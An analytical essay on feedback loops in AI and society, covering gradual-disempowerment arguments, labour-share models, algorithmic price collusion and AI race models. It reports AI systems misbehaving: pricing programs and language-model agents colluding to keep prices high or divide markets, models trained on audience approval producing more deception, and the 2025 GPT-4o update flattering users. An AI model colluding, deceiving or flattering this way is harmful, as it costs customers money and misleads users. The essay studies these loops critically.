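Public schools illustrate the participation claim. They produce a population that can do skilled work and pay more tax, which benefits the government. Children benefit too, but on this claim that isn't why the schools last. Several mechanisms could link the revenue to the schools' survival. Parents might strike or emigrate if the government closed the schools, which gives them bargaining power, the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold something. States with schools might have raised larger armies and conquered states without them, which is selection. A finance ministry might have seen revenue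 rise after it built schools and so built more, which is reinforcement. Or voters and ministers might simply want children to learn, which is intention. When Kulveit and colleagues write that states living on AI profits will have little incentive to represent their citizens, they seem to have bargaining power in mind.

AI would affect each of these loops differently. Bargaining power would fade as soon as strikes stopped hurting anyone. Selection among states works over generations, if at all. A voter who wants children to learn may still want that after a machine takes her job. So the participation claim predicts a large change only if most of what institutions have done for people came from bargaining power.

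Even then, losing the loop wouldn't turn institutions against people. A pension law that has lost its function stays in force until somebody repeals it, so anyone making the growth claim has to explain why somebody would.

In the growth claim, the practice is replacing people with AI systems, and its effect is lower costs or faster decisions. The beneficiaries are the company or department that grows as a result and whoever owns or runs it. The loop is selection, because people who refuse to make the change are replaced by people who will. But selection acts at different speeds on managers, companies and states. A board can dismiss a reluctant manager in a week, while an industry may take decades to lose its reluctant companies. There are only about 200 states and they seldom disappear, so selection among them has little effect. If a government replaces its officials, the more likely reason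 is a strategic dilemma, in which ministers fear falling behind a rival that has already done so.

Culture doesn't fit the growth claim as well. Songs and videos spread when people play and share them, so people do the selecting. As long as they do, culture still needs a human audience, although what holds people's attention may be bad for them.

### Governments that live on oil

Part of the paper's evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Such a government can pay its police and buy off its opponents without taxing citizens much, so it has less reason to give them a say, which is the effect the participation claim attributes to AI.

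Comparing countries is a weak test of whether oil money makes governments listen less to their citizens, because a country may have had an autocrat before it had oil. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) also gives Norway as a counterexample, an oil-rich democracy that invests its oil profits in a state fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, so perhaps such income strengthens whatever institutions a country has, which would be good for established democracies but bad for people under a dictator. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway isn't evidence of what happens when a government needs none of that. Researchers could learn more by following the same oil states as prices rise and fall.

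### How the three systems push one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to protect their jobs by voting, because the pressures spill over from one system to another. Companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of the profit to influence politicians and public opinion, which would bring them looser rules and more profit. AI would also give governments more control over what citizens see and do, making it harder for citizens to organise. In a later discussion, one co-author was most worried that the idea of handing power to AI as fast as possible might become popular.

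One critic asked why systems that reinforce one another wouldn't keep each other good, given that they start out that way. The question is fair, because this feedback amplifies changes in either direction. It also doesn't always grow without limit. Suppose that people's share of income falls by 10 points, that each point lost costs them half a point of political influence, and that each point of influence lost costs them another half a point of income. Their income share falls by 10 points, then 2.5, then about 0.6, and settles after a total fall of about 13.3. If each effect were 1.2 points instead of half a point, the successive falls would be 10, 14.4 and 20.7, and would keep growing until something else stopped them. The systems reinforce each other in both cases. Whether the loss stays modest or becomes a collapse depends on whether the two effects multiplied together come to more than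 1, and the argument includes no estimate of either.

### Would the owners lose too?

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers solve single-system alignment, because he expects people to voluntarily give AI more and more power in a vicious cycle.

Another reader of the paper wanted more concrete scenarios and more of the empirical claims that the argument relies on. The reader agreed that society's concern for people depends partly on their work, but expected power to end up with a few people rather than with no one. The reader argued that human shareholders will own the profits and can change what the machines do, as long as AI systems don't lie outrageously to their makers or get property rights too early, and nobody starts a world war. The reader asked how shareholders would then lose their purchasing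 power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the state built gold statues for AI gods.

One of the authors replied that much of the harm would come from competition as a whole. A chief executive who notices his company doing something bad can stop it, but he can't stop rivals from doing the same. The author added that politicians already leave some plainly harmful arrangements in place because of their incentives, and that shareholders know very little about what their companies do. The reader remained unconvinced, answering that companies still serve their shareholders fairly well. The reply explains why most people might find the harm hard to stop, but not how the owners would lose. If the owners don't lose, the growth benefits some humans, and the story resembles corporate welfare more than the fish farms.

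Another commenter argued that single-system alignment would be enough, because honest AI advisers would warn the people in charge, a point Shulman had also made to Critch. The commenter added that leaders wouldn't need to coordinate, since each could refuse changes that would take away their power. An author answered that leaders serve their institutions as much as they control them, and that AI systems will be loyal to the institution. British tax officials still collect money in the name of the king, who once had much say over it and now has almost none.

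This comes close to treating an institution as an agent with aims of its own, but it can be restated as a mechanism. Suppose a ministry's AI system follows the ministry's written rules, and changing a rule requires approval from three committees, all advised by the same system. The minister would then be in charge only in name. If she could rewrite the rules herself, the system would serve her. The king is a doubtful example, though. As a commenter pointed out, Charles I was executed and James II deposed after defying Parliament, and later kings gave up power with that in mind. A closer parallel to that history would be AI systems seizing some countries by force, after which other countries gave in.

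Another author relied on competition on speed, as Critch does with his boards. He imagined one group that hands everything to AI and another that insists on staying in charge, and expected only the first to survive. The critic saw no reason why both couldn't survive, and thought that staying in charge might delay the second group once rather than slow its growth permanently.

Whether keeping humans in charge delays growth once or slows it permanently makes a large difference. Suppose two groups start at equal size and both double every year. If the group that keeps humans in charge loses three months at the start, it will always be about 84% as large as the other and hold 46% of the total. If it instead grows by 90% a year while the other grows by 100%, it will hold 37% of the total after ten years and 7% after fifty. Companies that require human approval could already provide some evidence,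 since researchers could check whether their growth rate recovers after a slow start or stays lower.

The slow pace of the process might also help people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they can respond to problems as they emerge, with help from AI and a better understanding than they have now. If everybody were losing power, they would all have a strong reason to stop it. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that existing models assume a society still able to think and respond. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the losses may be too subtle to detect until people have already given up their authority.

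In a comment on Kulveit's post, Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad at all. The aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution, and people generally don't regret it. He doesn't dispute the mechanism. But the aristocrats lost influence to other people, who could be expected to care about people.

### Attempts to fill in the loops

A few months after the paper came out, Douglas wrote in *gradual disempowerment concrete research projects* that the paper had mostly been about how things might go wrong. He listed projects for other researchers and promised more formal work. In 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* still called for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. It repeated Kulveit and colleagues' priorities of distinguishing helpful uses of AI from those that displace human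 influence, finding the tipping points, and measuring which remedies work.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a sequence in which public outrage about selected issues makes human deliberation look inefficient, so officials delegate more decisions to AI. Officials who no longer make the decisions lose the ability to make them, and eventually can't challenge what the AI decides. The sequence ends there as written, but it would become a self-reinforcing loop if the officials' lost skills made human deliberation look even worse, leading them to delegate still more. This loop would work within a single institution, without any rivals. A government could test for it by having officials decide a sample of cases unaided every year and checking whether they got worse.

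*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in real use of chatbots. It predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI systems working alone. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, an increasing amount of important work will drift away from those values. This is a selection claim in which the variant is the team, the advantage is efficiency, and the drift in values is a by-product. Chatbot conversations can show how users give up their judgement, but finding out whether teams that do so win more business requires data about markets.

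Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe positive feedback, which makes the loss of influence worse, but leave out negative feedback, which would slow it down. In their account, society therefore slides towards disaster without real opposition. Jedlička thinks this unlikely, since people have often resisted disruptive technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He expects people who lose their jobs to AI to organise against it, while those whose living depends on AI companies defend it. He also expects countries to diverge. For instance, the European Union's social protections might help it absorb job losses, and China's government could restrict AI more tightly. Disempowerment would then not be the same everywhere,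 let alone "global and permanent".

Jedlička in effect asks whether people could act like a thermostat, noticing that they are losing influence and acting to get it back. The weak point is their power to change anything. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also mentions the Writers Guild of America, whose members went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, but a strike works because studios need writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. The strongest counterexamples would be groups that win concessions although nobody needs their work. Pensioners may be one, since many governments treat them well after they have stopped working, partly because they vote. Jedlička admits that he hasn't specified when each of his mechanisms becomes decisive.

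### From falling labour income to weaker political influence

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part of the argument as a flowchart. Widespread use of AI puts people out of work, and they end up unable to afford the basics. A government could interrupt this at any point by giving them money, so a complete path must also include a reason why it doesn't. One such path has five links.

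*AI takes over tasks, and workers get a smaller share of income.* *What is Work For?* (2026) cites evidence that earlier technological progress reduced labour's share. In the model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), labour's share of income in the market sector is

*ℓ = 1 − I × c^(1 − σ)*

where *I* is the share of tasks that machines do, *c* is the effective cost of capital, and *σ* measures how easily one task can replace another. If *σ* is 1, labour's share is simply the share of tasks that people still do, so automating 60% of tasks instead of 40% cuts it from 60% to 40%. But if *σ* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.25, workers still get 60% of income after machines have taken over 80% of tasks, because the work that only people can do has become expensive. (These values are invented.) Further automation lowers the share in either case.

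New tasks for people would break this link if they appeared as fast as AI took over old ones. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) finds that, in its simulations, labour's share of income can collapse completely when capital is very plentiful, but can also stabilise or rise. The historical record is also less clear than it looks. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes that much of the measured rise in capital's share comes from housing and mark-ups, and that evidence is mixed on whether displacement by AI is visible yet in the economy as a whole.

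*Most people then have less economic weight.* A smaller labour share of income needn't mean lower pay. If output per worker rises from £60,000 to £100,000 while labour's share falls from 50% to 40%, the average wage rises from £30,000 to £40,000. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised economies it examines, assuming that their markets are competitive. If so, a lower share could make workers richer even as they matter less to the economy. If capital were widely owned, people would gain as owners the economic weight they lost as workers. The same paper predicts political dangers, including for the stability of democracies, if workers own little capital.

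*The government comes to rely on taxing AI profits instead of wages.* It would still need the owners of the AI companies, who could threaten to move abroad. So this link is more likely to lead to a few people gaining influence than to everyone losing it, and it fails if most citizens are owners.

*Strikes and tax revolts lose their force.* A strike by people whose work an AI system can do costs the employer very little. *What is Work For?* points out that AI affects non-routine office work as well as routine work, so professionals could lose this power too. But replaceable workers still have leverage if even a small group remains hard to replace and is willing to act for the rest. For example, electricians who can shut down a data centre might do more to protect other people's pensions than a million clerks could by striking.

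*The government pays less attention to what people want.* This is the weakest link, because people without jobs can still vote, and ministers who ignore most voters normally lose elections. Something else has to weaken the vote, such as campaign money from AI owners or control over what voters see. Falling labour income doesn't produce either by itself, although rising profits could pay for both. Courts and fair elections would break the link, as would resistance of the kind that Jedlička expects. Researchers could test the link now by comparing democracies where labour's share of income has fallen quickly with those where it has barely changed. If governments follow majority opinion equally closely in both groups, that would be evidence against the link, at least for falls as small as those so far.

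## Loops that have been measured: pricing algorithms and chatbots competing for approval

The argument about disempowerment has to rely on comparisons between countries and on plausible guesses, because nobody can rerun a society with one causal link removed. Researchers can rerun a simulated market as often as they like, and economists have used one to trace a complete feedback loop in which pricing programs learn to overcharge customers and keep doing so because it is profitable.

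### Two programs that learn to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up a market where two sellers of similar but not identical products each leave pricing to a program. In every period both programs choose one of 15 prices at the same time, and customers decide what to buy. The sellers face a dilemma like that of the two lenders. If both prices are high, either seller can earn more for a while by cutting its own. If both keep cutting, prices fall to the competitive level, where neither seller gains by changing its price alone and both earn less than if they had kept prices high.

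The programs use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error, and start with no knowledge of the market. Each program keeps a table with a number for every combination of a situation (the two prices in the last period) and a price it could charge now. There are 225 situations and 15 prices, so the table has 3,375 entries. Each number estimates the total profit, now and later, that the price will bring in that situation. After each period the program revises the entry it has just used:

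*new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the next situation)*

The learning rate α sets how much the latest experience counts, and δ sets how much next period's profit counts compared with this period's. In the main experiments, δ was 0.95.

Suppose that α is 0.15 and that a high price has a value of 5 (the profits and values are invented). The program charges it, earns 0.3, and reaches a situation whose best value is 6. The new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15. Suppose a low price also has a value of 5 and earns 0.4 at first. If the rival then cuts its price too, the best value in the next situation may be only 4, and the value of the low price falls to 4.88. The next time the program is in the original situation, it will be more likely to choose the high price.

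A program that always chose the price with the highest value would never find out about the other prices, so the program also chooses prices at random, less often as time goes on. At the setting Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, it chooses at random two times in three after 100,000 periods and about one time in 55 after a million.

They ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment. Once the programs had settled down, their profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the settings. The figure was 85% at the most closely examined setting, and it fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

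To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program's cut was about 13%. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit, typically by 3% or 4%. Economists call the other program's response punishment, but it happens simply because a lower price has the highest value in that program's table once the first program's price has dropped.

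They also removed parts of the mechanism. A program without a memory of last period's prices can't respond to a cut, and a program with a δ of zero ignores what a response would cost it. In both cases profits stayed fairly close to the competitive level. When δ was 0.35, the gain was 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to one of the 15 allowed prices.

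### Elster's five conditions, applied to a program

This case is simple enough to check against Elster's five conditions. The practice is charging high prices, the effect is extra profit, and the group that benefits is the two sellers. The practice has this effect as long as both programs charge high prices, and the effect benefits the group because the profit goes to the sellers, at their customers' expense.

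Elster also requires that nobody who produces the practice intends its effect. Whether pricing software meets this condition depends on how we describe the effect. Anyone who installs the software hopes for more profit, so the condition fails if the effect is profit. But sellers need not intend the way the software raises profit, which is by making it unprofitable for a rival to undercut them. The condition holds if we describe the effect as freedom from price wars, since nobody programmed the software to bring that about.

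The requirement that the beneficiaries don't recognise the effect is harder to meet. A seller whose margins keep growing may well work out why, but the program would go on as before because its learning rule uses only his profits. If he then kept the software *because* it prevents price wars, there would also be an intentional explanation, and Elster's condition would fail although the loop was still running. This supports Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, who dropped the conditions about intention and recognition.

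The last condition is the feedback loop, and here we can follow each step. A high price brings profit, the profit raises an entry in the program's table, and the higher entry makes the program choose that price again. The rival's program does the same. The loop passes through the sellers, or at least through software that acts for them. Changing δ or removing the memory breaks the loop, and the high prices mostly disappear. Few functional explanations in social science have had such direct evidence.

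The loop works by reinforcement, not selection, because the same two programs change their behavior. Selection might also operate outside the experiment, since owners would probably get rid of a program that earned little.

Customers in this market lose because the sellers have stopped competing, so it would be wrong to blame competition for the harm. The sellers escape their dilemma, whereas in the story of the fish farms everyone loses because the farmers can't stop competing.

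Calvano and colleagues admit that their programs learn very slowly. With moderate settings they took about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years if they change prices every five minutes, although profits started to rise much earlier. When the researchers gave trained programs new opponents, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. So a seller could train a program in advance, but would have to let it adjust to its real rivals.

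### Petrol stations in Germany

It is harder to show that real sellers' programs do the same, because firms rarely disclose what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which have been legally required to report every price change to a public authority since 2013. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017.

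The researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from the prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article of the same title. A station that adopts the software should suddenly change its prices more often, respond to rivals faster, and react differently to oil prices and the weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

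Comparing adopters with other stations wouldn't isolate the software's effect, since an ambitious manager might buy the software and also raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore looked at the share of each brand's stations using the software. If the share is high, the brand's headquarters has probably encouraged adoption, for example by paying part of the cost, and that decision shouldn't depend on who manages a particular station. They estimated that adoption raised margins (what a station earns above the wholesale price) by about 15%.

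Margins rose only at stations that had competitors, which suggests that the software did more than predict demand better. Better prediction alone should help a station without rivals about as much as one with several. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with places where none had. Stations in these places also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This is similar to what the simulated programs did.

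In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the programs, as expected if the programs needed time to learn. The estimates depend on the method. In that version, they looked at three habits instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters, and estimated that margins rose 9% on average.

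The loop is an inference here, because the researchers couldn't see inside the programs. The year's delay could also be the time owners took to trust the software and adjust its settings. Nobody knows which program each station used. If neighbouring stations bought the same one, it might have used data from all of them to raise prices, which needs no trial and error. Petrol is also a favourable case, since stations can see each other's prices at any time, and Shell had introduced a policy of matching competitors' prices in 2015. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), researchers still dispute how serious the threat is in other markets.

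### The same prices from other mechanisms

According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), most experiments on this subject use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that sellers commonly use it. The paper also cites a finding that Q-learning programs don't collude if they experiment enough.

Pricing algorithms don't always raise prices, and the choice of learning method seems to matter a lot. Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning programs kept prices high even when the products were identical. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tried seven other methods in a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. They ran every pairing of these methods, including each method with itself, for ten million periods. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, a method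 that favours prices it has tried only a few times, 20 ended near the competitive price. Only five of the seven pairings with UCB did, and when two UCB programs met, prices stayed near the maximum.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically that Q-learning firms can get permanently stuck at high prices without any threat of retaliation. Programs that learn only from the prices they charge seem to be prone to this, while programs that also calculate what other prices would have earned tend to price competitively. For example, a program might try a low price while its rival's price is also low, earn little, and record a low value for that price. If the rival later raises its price, the low price might be very profitable, but its recorded value will stay low unless the program tries it again.

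In this version the high price persists because the program has stopped testing the alternatives. Some economists have suggested that regulators search pricing software for retaliation, but that search would find nothing wrong here. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) mentions another result of this kind, in which prices come close to the monopoly level even though the programs cannot make threats.

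Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had a language model set prices for each seller in a simulated market and instructed it in plain language to maximise long-term profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or price wars, or that the competitor was a machine. Without special training, the models quickly raised prices above the competitive level. A later version of the paper reported the same result with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

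Fish and colleagues also tested two sets of instructions that differed by only a few lines. One repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's. A seller could therefore raise prices with an instruction that doesn't look suspicious.

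These models write out their reasoning before choosing a price, and they wrote more about avoiding price wars when they set higher prices. To test whether the reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier point in the simulation, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage in favour of avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The model then set substantially higher prices.

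The mechanism in this experiment differs from Q-learning's because nothing in the model changes as it earns money. The model reads the history of the market, writes about what the competitor might do, and picks a price. Past profits influence the next price only because the model reads about them. This account is close to an intentional explanation, if we are willing to attribute aims and beliefs to a language model. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose how much of several goods to sell divided the market between them, again without instructions to do so.

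Changing what the models see and how they set prices can remove the effect. Bichler and colleagues found that models kept prices high when they set one price every period and could see the full history of both sellers' prices. Models that saw only a summary, and set probabilities for a range of prices every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could miss the cause of the change.

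### Training language models on approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Scott Alexander's Moloch, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models become less honest when developers train them to win over an audience. They used two small models that anyone can download, a Qwen model and a Llama model. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

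For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. A third model simulated 20 people with different personalities, who each chose a message and gave reasons. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the majority's favourite and discarded the other message. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the 20 people's reasons. They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on new material, and used another model to check the messages for deception and similar faults.

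The table gives the results in per cent. "Wins" is the share of choices that went to the trained model, so 50 means no improvement.

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained on favourites | Qwen, favourites and reasons | Llama, untrained | Llama, trained on favourites | Llama, favourites and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: wins | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misleading pitches | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
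| Elections: wins | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist statements | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Social media: wins | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

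Nearly every kind of harmful message became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't say. In a post about a bombing that killed at least 78 people, a trained model gave the death toll as 80.

The paper's abstract makes the effects sound larger and neater than they were. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but nobody bought anything, and 6.3 is the number of percentage points by which one model beat an even split. The two figures also come from different training methods. With the method that gained 6.3 points, deception rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation and populism. The most alarming figure, a 188.6%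 rise in disinformation on social media, does come from the same model and training method as the 7.5-point gain reported with it, and amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred.

El and Zou showed that training on approval can make models more deceptive. For a functional explanation, deception would also have to spread *because* audiences approve of it, and the evidence for that is weaker. In sales, Qwen's misleading pitches became 57% more common, but it gained almost no additional customers. On social media, Llama gained more readers while its disinformation fell by up to 29%.

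Qwen also probably had few misleading examples to learn from. If it misled people as often during training as it did in the test before training, about 19 of its 2,048 sales pitches would have been misleading. Perhaps training on the pitches the audience preferred taught it a livelier style with more specific claims, some of which happened to be false. Deception would then be a by-product of selection for approval, as the sound of the heart is a by-product of pumping blood. One could test this by showing the audience pairs of messages that differ only in whether one claim is true and seeing which they choose.

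El and Zou checked approval with real people, but only for Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The competition was still quite artificial, since each model competed with itself during training and no company lost customers to another. The experiment did include reinforcement, in a single pass through the training data.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

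Something similar happened in April 2025 with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

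OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its model by scoring answers with a combination of signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and it believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

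The update bore out Hendrycks's warning about rewarding AI systems for pleasing people. Approval shaped the model during training and then helped OpenAI decide whether to release it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not include one for flattery. OpenAI went ahead because the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so this check had the same weakness as the training.

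This is convincing as a reinforcement loop, but the evidence comes only from OpenAI, which calls it an early assessment and says that each of several changes "may have played a part". OpenAI could measure the effect of the thumbs-up signal by retraining the model without it and comparing how often the two versions flatter users, but it didn't report such a test. A published result would also be useful to other AI companies that collect user ratings.

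OpenAI could stop the loop because it controlled every part of it. It chose the signals, decided which version to release, and still had the old version. It also had good reasons to stop, since it hadn't wanted a flattering chatbot and the behaviour was embarrassing and possibly dangerous. Boudry and Friederich would see OpenAI as a breeder who produced a bad-tempered animal and went back to the previous line.

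### Who can stop the loop, and who wants to

People chose the reward in all of these cases. Calvano and colleagues chose profit, El and Zou chose the approval of 20 imaginary people, and OpenAI chose a mixture. Each loop ran within one market or one kind of task, and none caused society to lose control of anything. Drivers in some German towns may have paid too much for petrol, but they could still vote, and the government could still see every price.

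The petrol stations come closest to the agentless stories, because the people who can easily stop the loop profit from it. A station owner who switches off the software loses some of the extra profit, and drivers can't tell whether the software or the price of oil has raised what they pay. A competition authority could still test or restrict the programs without the owners' consent. For the loop to end in a loss of control, the extra profit would also have to weaken the authority, perhaps by paying for lobbyists. The petrol study didn't look for that, but someone could check whether the industries that gain most from pricing software spend more on opposing rules about it.

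## Races between AI companies: anticipation, selection or excuse

A petrol station owner who switches off his pricing software loses the extra profit it brings. Several AI companies say they are in a similar position, because any of them could slow its riskiest research but would lose out while its rivals pulled ahead. When a company says that the race made it do something, it can mean one of three things.

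On the *anticipation* reading, a company expects its rivals to gain if it holds back. On the *selection* reading, companies that hold back shrink, until most of the industry consists of companies that didn't hold back. On the *excuse* reading, a company cites competition to justify something it wanted to do anyway.

If every rival stopped, a company that was only afraid of falling behind would stop too, while one that was using competition as an excuse would find another reason to go on. Selection doesn't depend on anyone's reasons, so to test for it a researcher would look at which companies grow.

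### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) gives a mathematical model of the anticipation reading. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

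A team gets 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same *s* and win equally often. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

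*s = μ / (en)*

or at complete safety if μ is at least *en*. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team can then expect a payoff of 0.25, although both could expect 0.5 if they took full precautions. This is a strategic dilemma, like the one that the two lenders face.

Risk rises with enmity and with the number of teams. It falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. What the teams know also matters, and here the result is less intuitive. These are the chances of disaster when the enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

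| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the second-best team can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than the leader's advantage in capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the other team could win with a safety just under 0.4. It would prefer that, because winning would give it a payoff of just under 0.4 and losing would give it 0.3. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.4, because the other team then gains nothing by undercutting it. A close race is therefore more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

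A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. The title of a July 2026 experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, suggests that people may behave this way too.

Later models disagree about what keeps a race going. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, a low risk of disaster sustains racing, a high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that companies race however large the disaster would be, because a shared disaster hurts a company equally whoever causes it and so doesn't affect the choice between being first and being second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the assumed payoffs, arguing that racing isn't in a party's own interest,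 partly because it makes the opponent more likely to race.

Armstrong and his colleagues' model has no feedback loop. Teams choose once and none of them grows or shrinks, so the model can't be used to study selection. It also has no accidents during the race, and a team learns whether it was careful enough only after it has won.

Models in which developers compete over many rounds come closer to the selection reading. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay for precautions and move more slowly than careless ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that a careless developer is found out and earns nothing. Suppose the careless developer works twice as fast and takes two-thirds of the market, but loses all of it to the careful one if the public finds out. Ignoring the cost of precautions, the careful developer does better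 on average if the chance of exposure is above one in four, so competition can favour either kind of developer.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

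Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

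This is a clear case of anticipation. Selection can't explain the change, since by Anthropic's own account no careful company had yet lost out in this way. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, investors' valuation of Anthropic rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, while the pledge was still in force. But Anthropic had managed to introduce the safeguards it needed, so this growth doesn't show that an actual pause would have done the company little harm.

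Anthropic says in an appendix to the policy that if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development as needed until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that all its main competitors were controlling the risk, it would match their controls, and delay development until it could.

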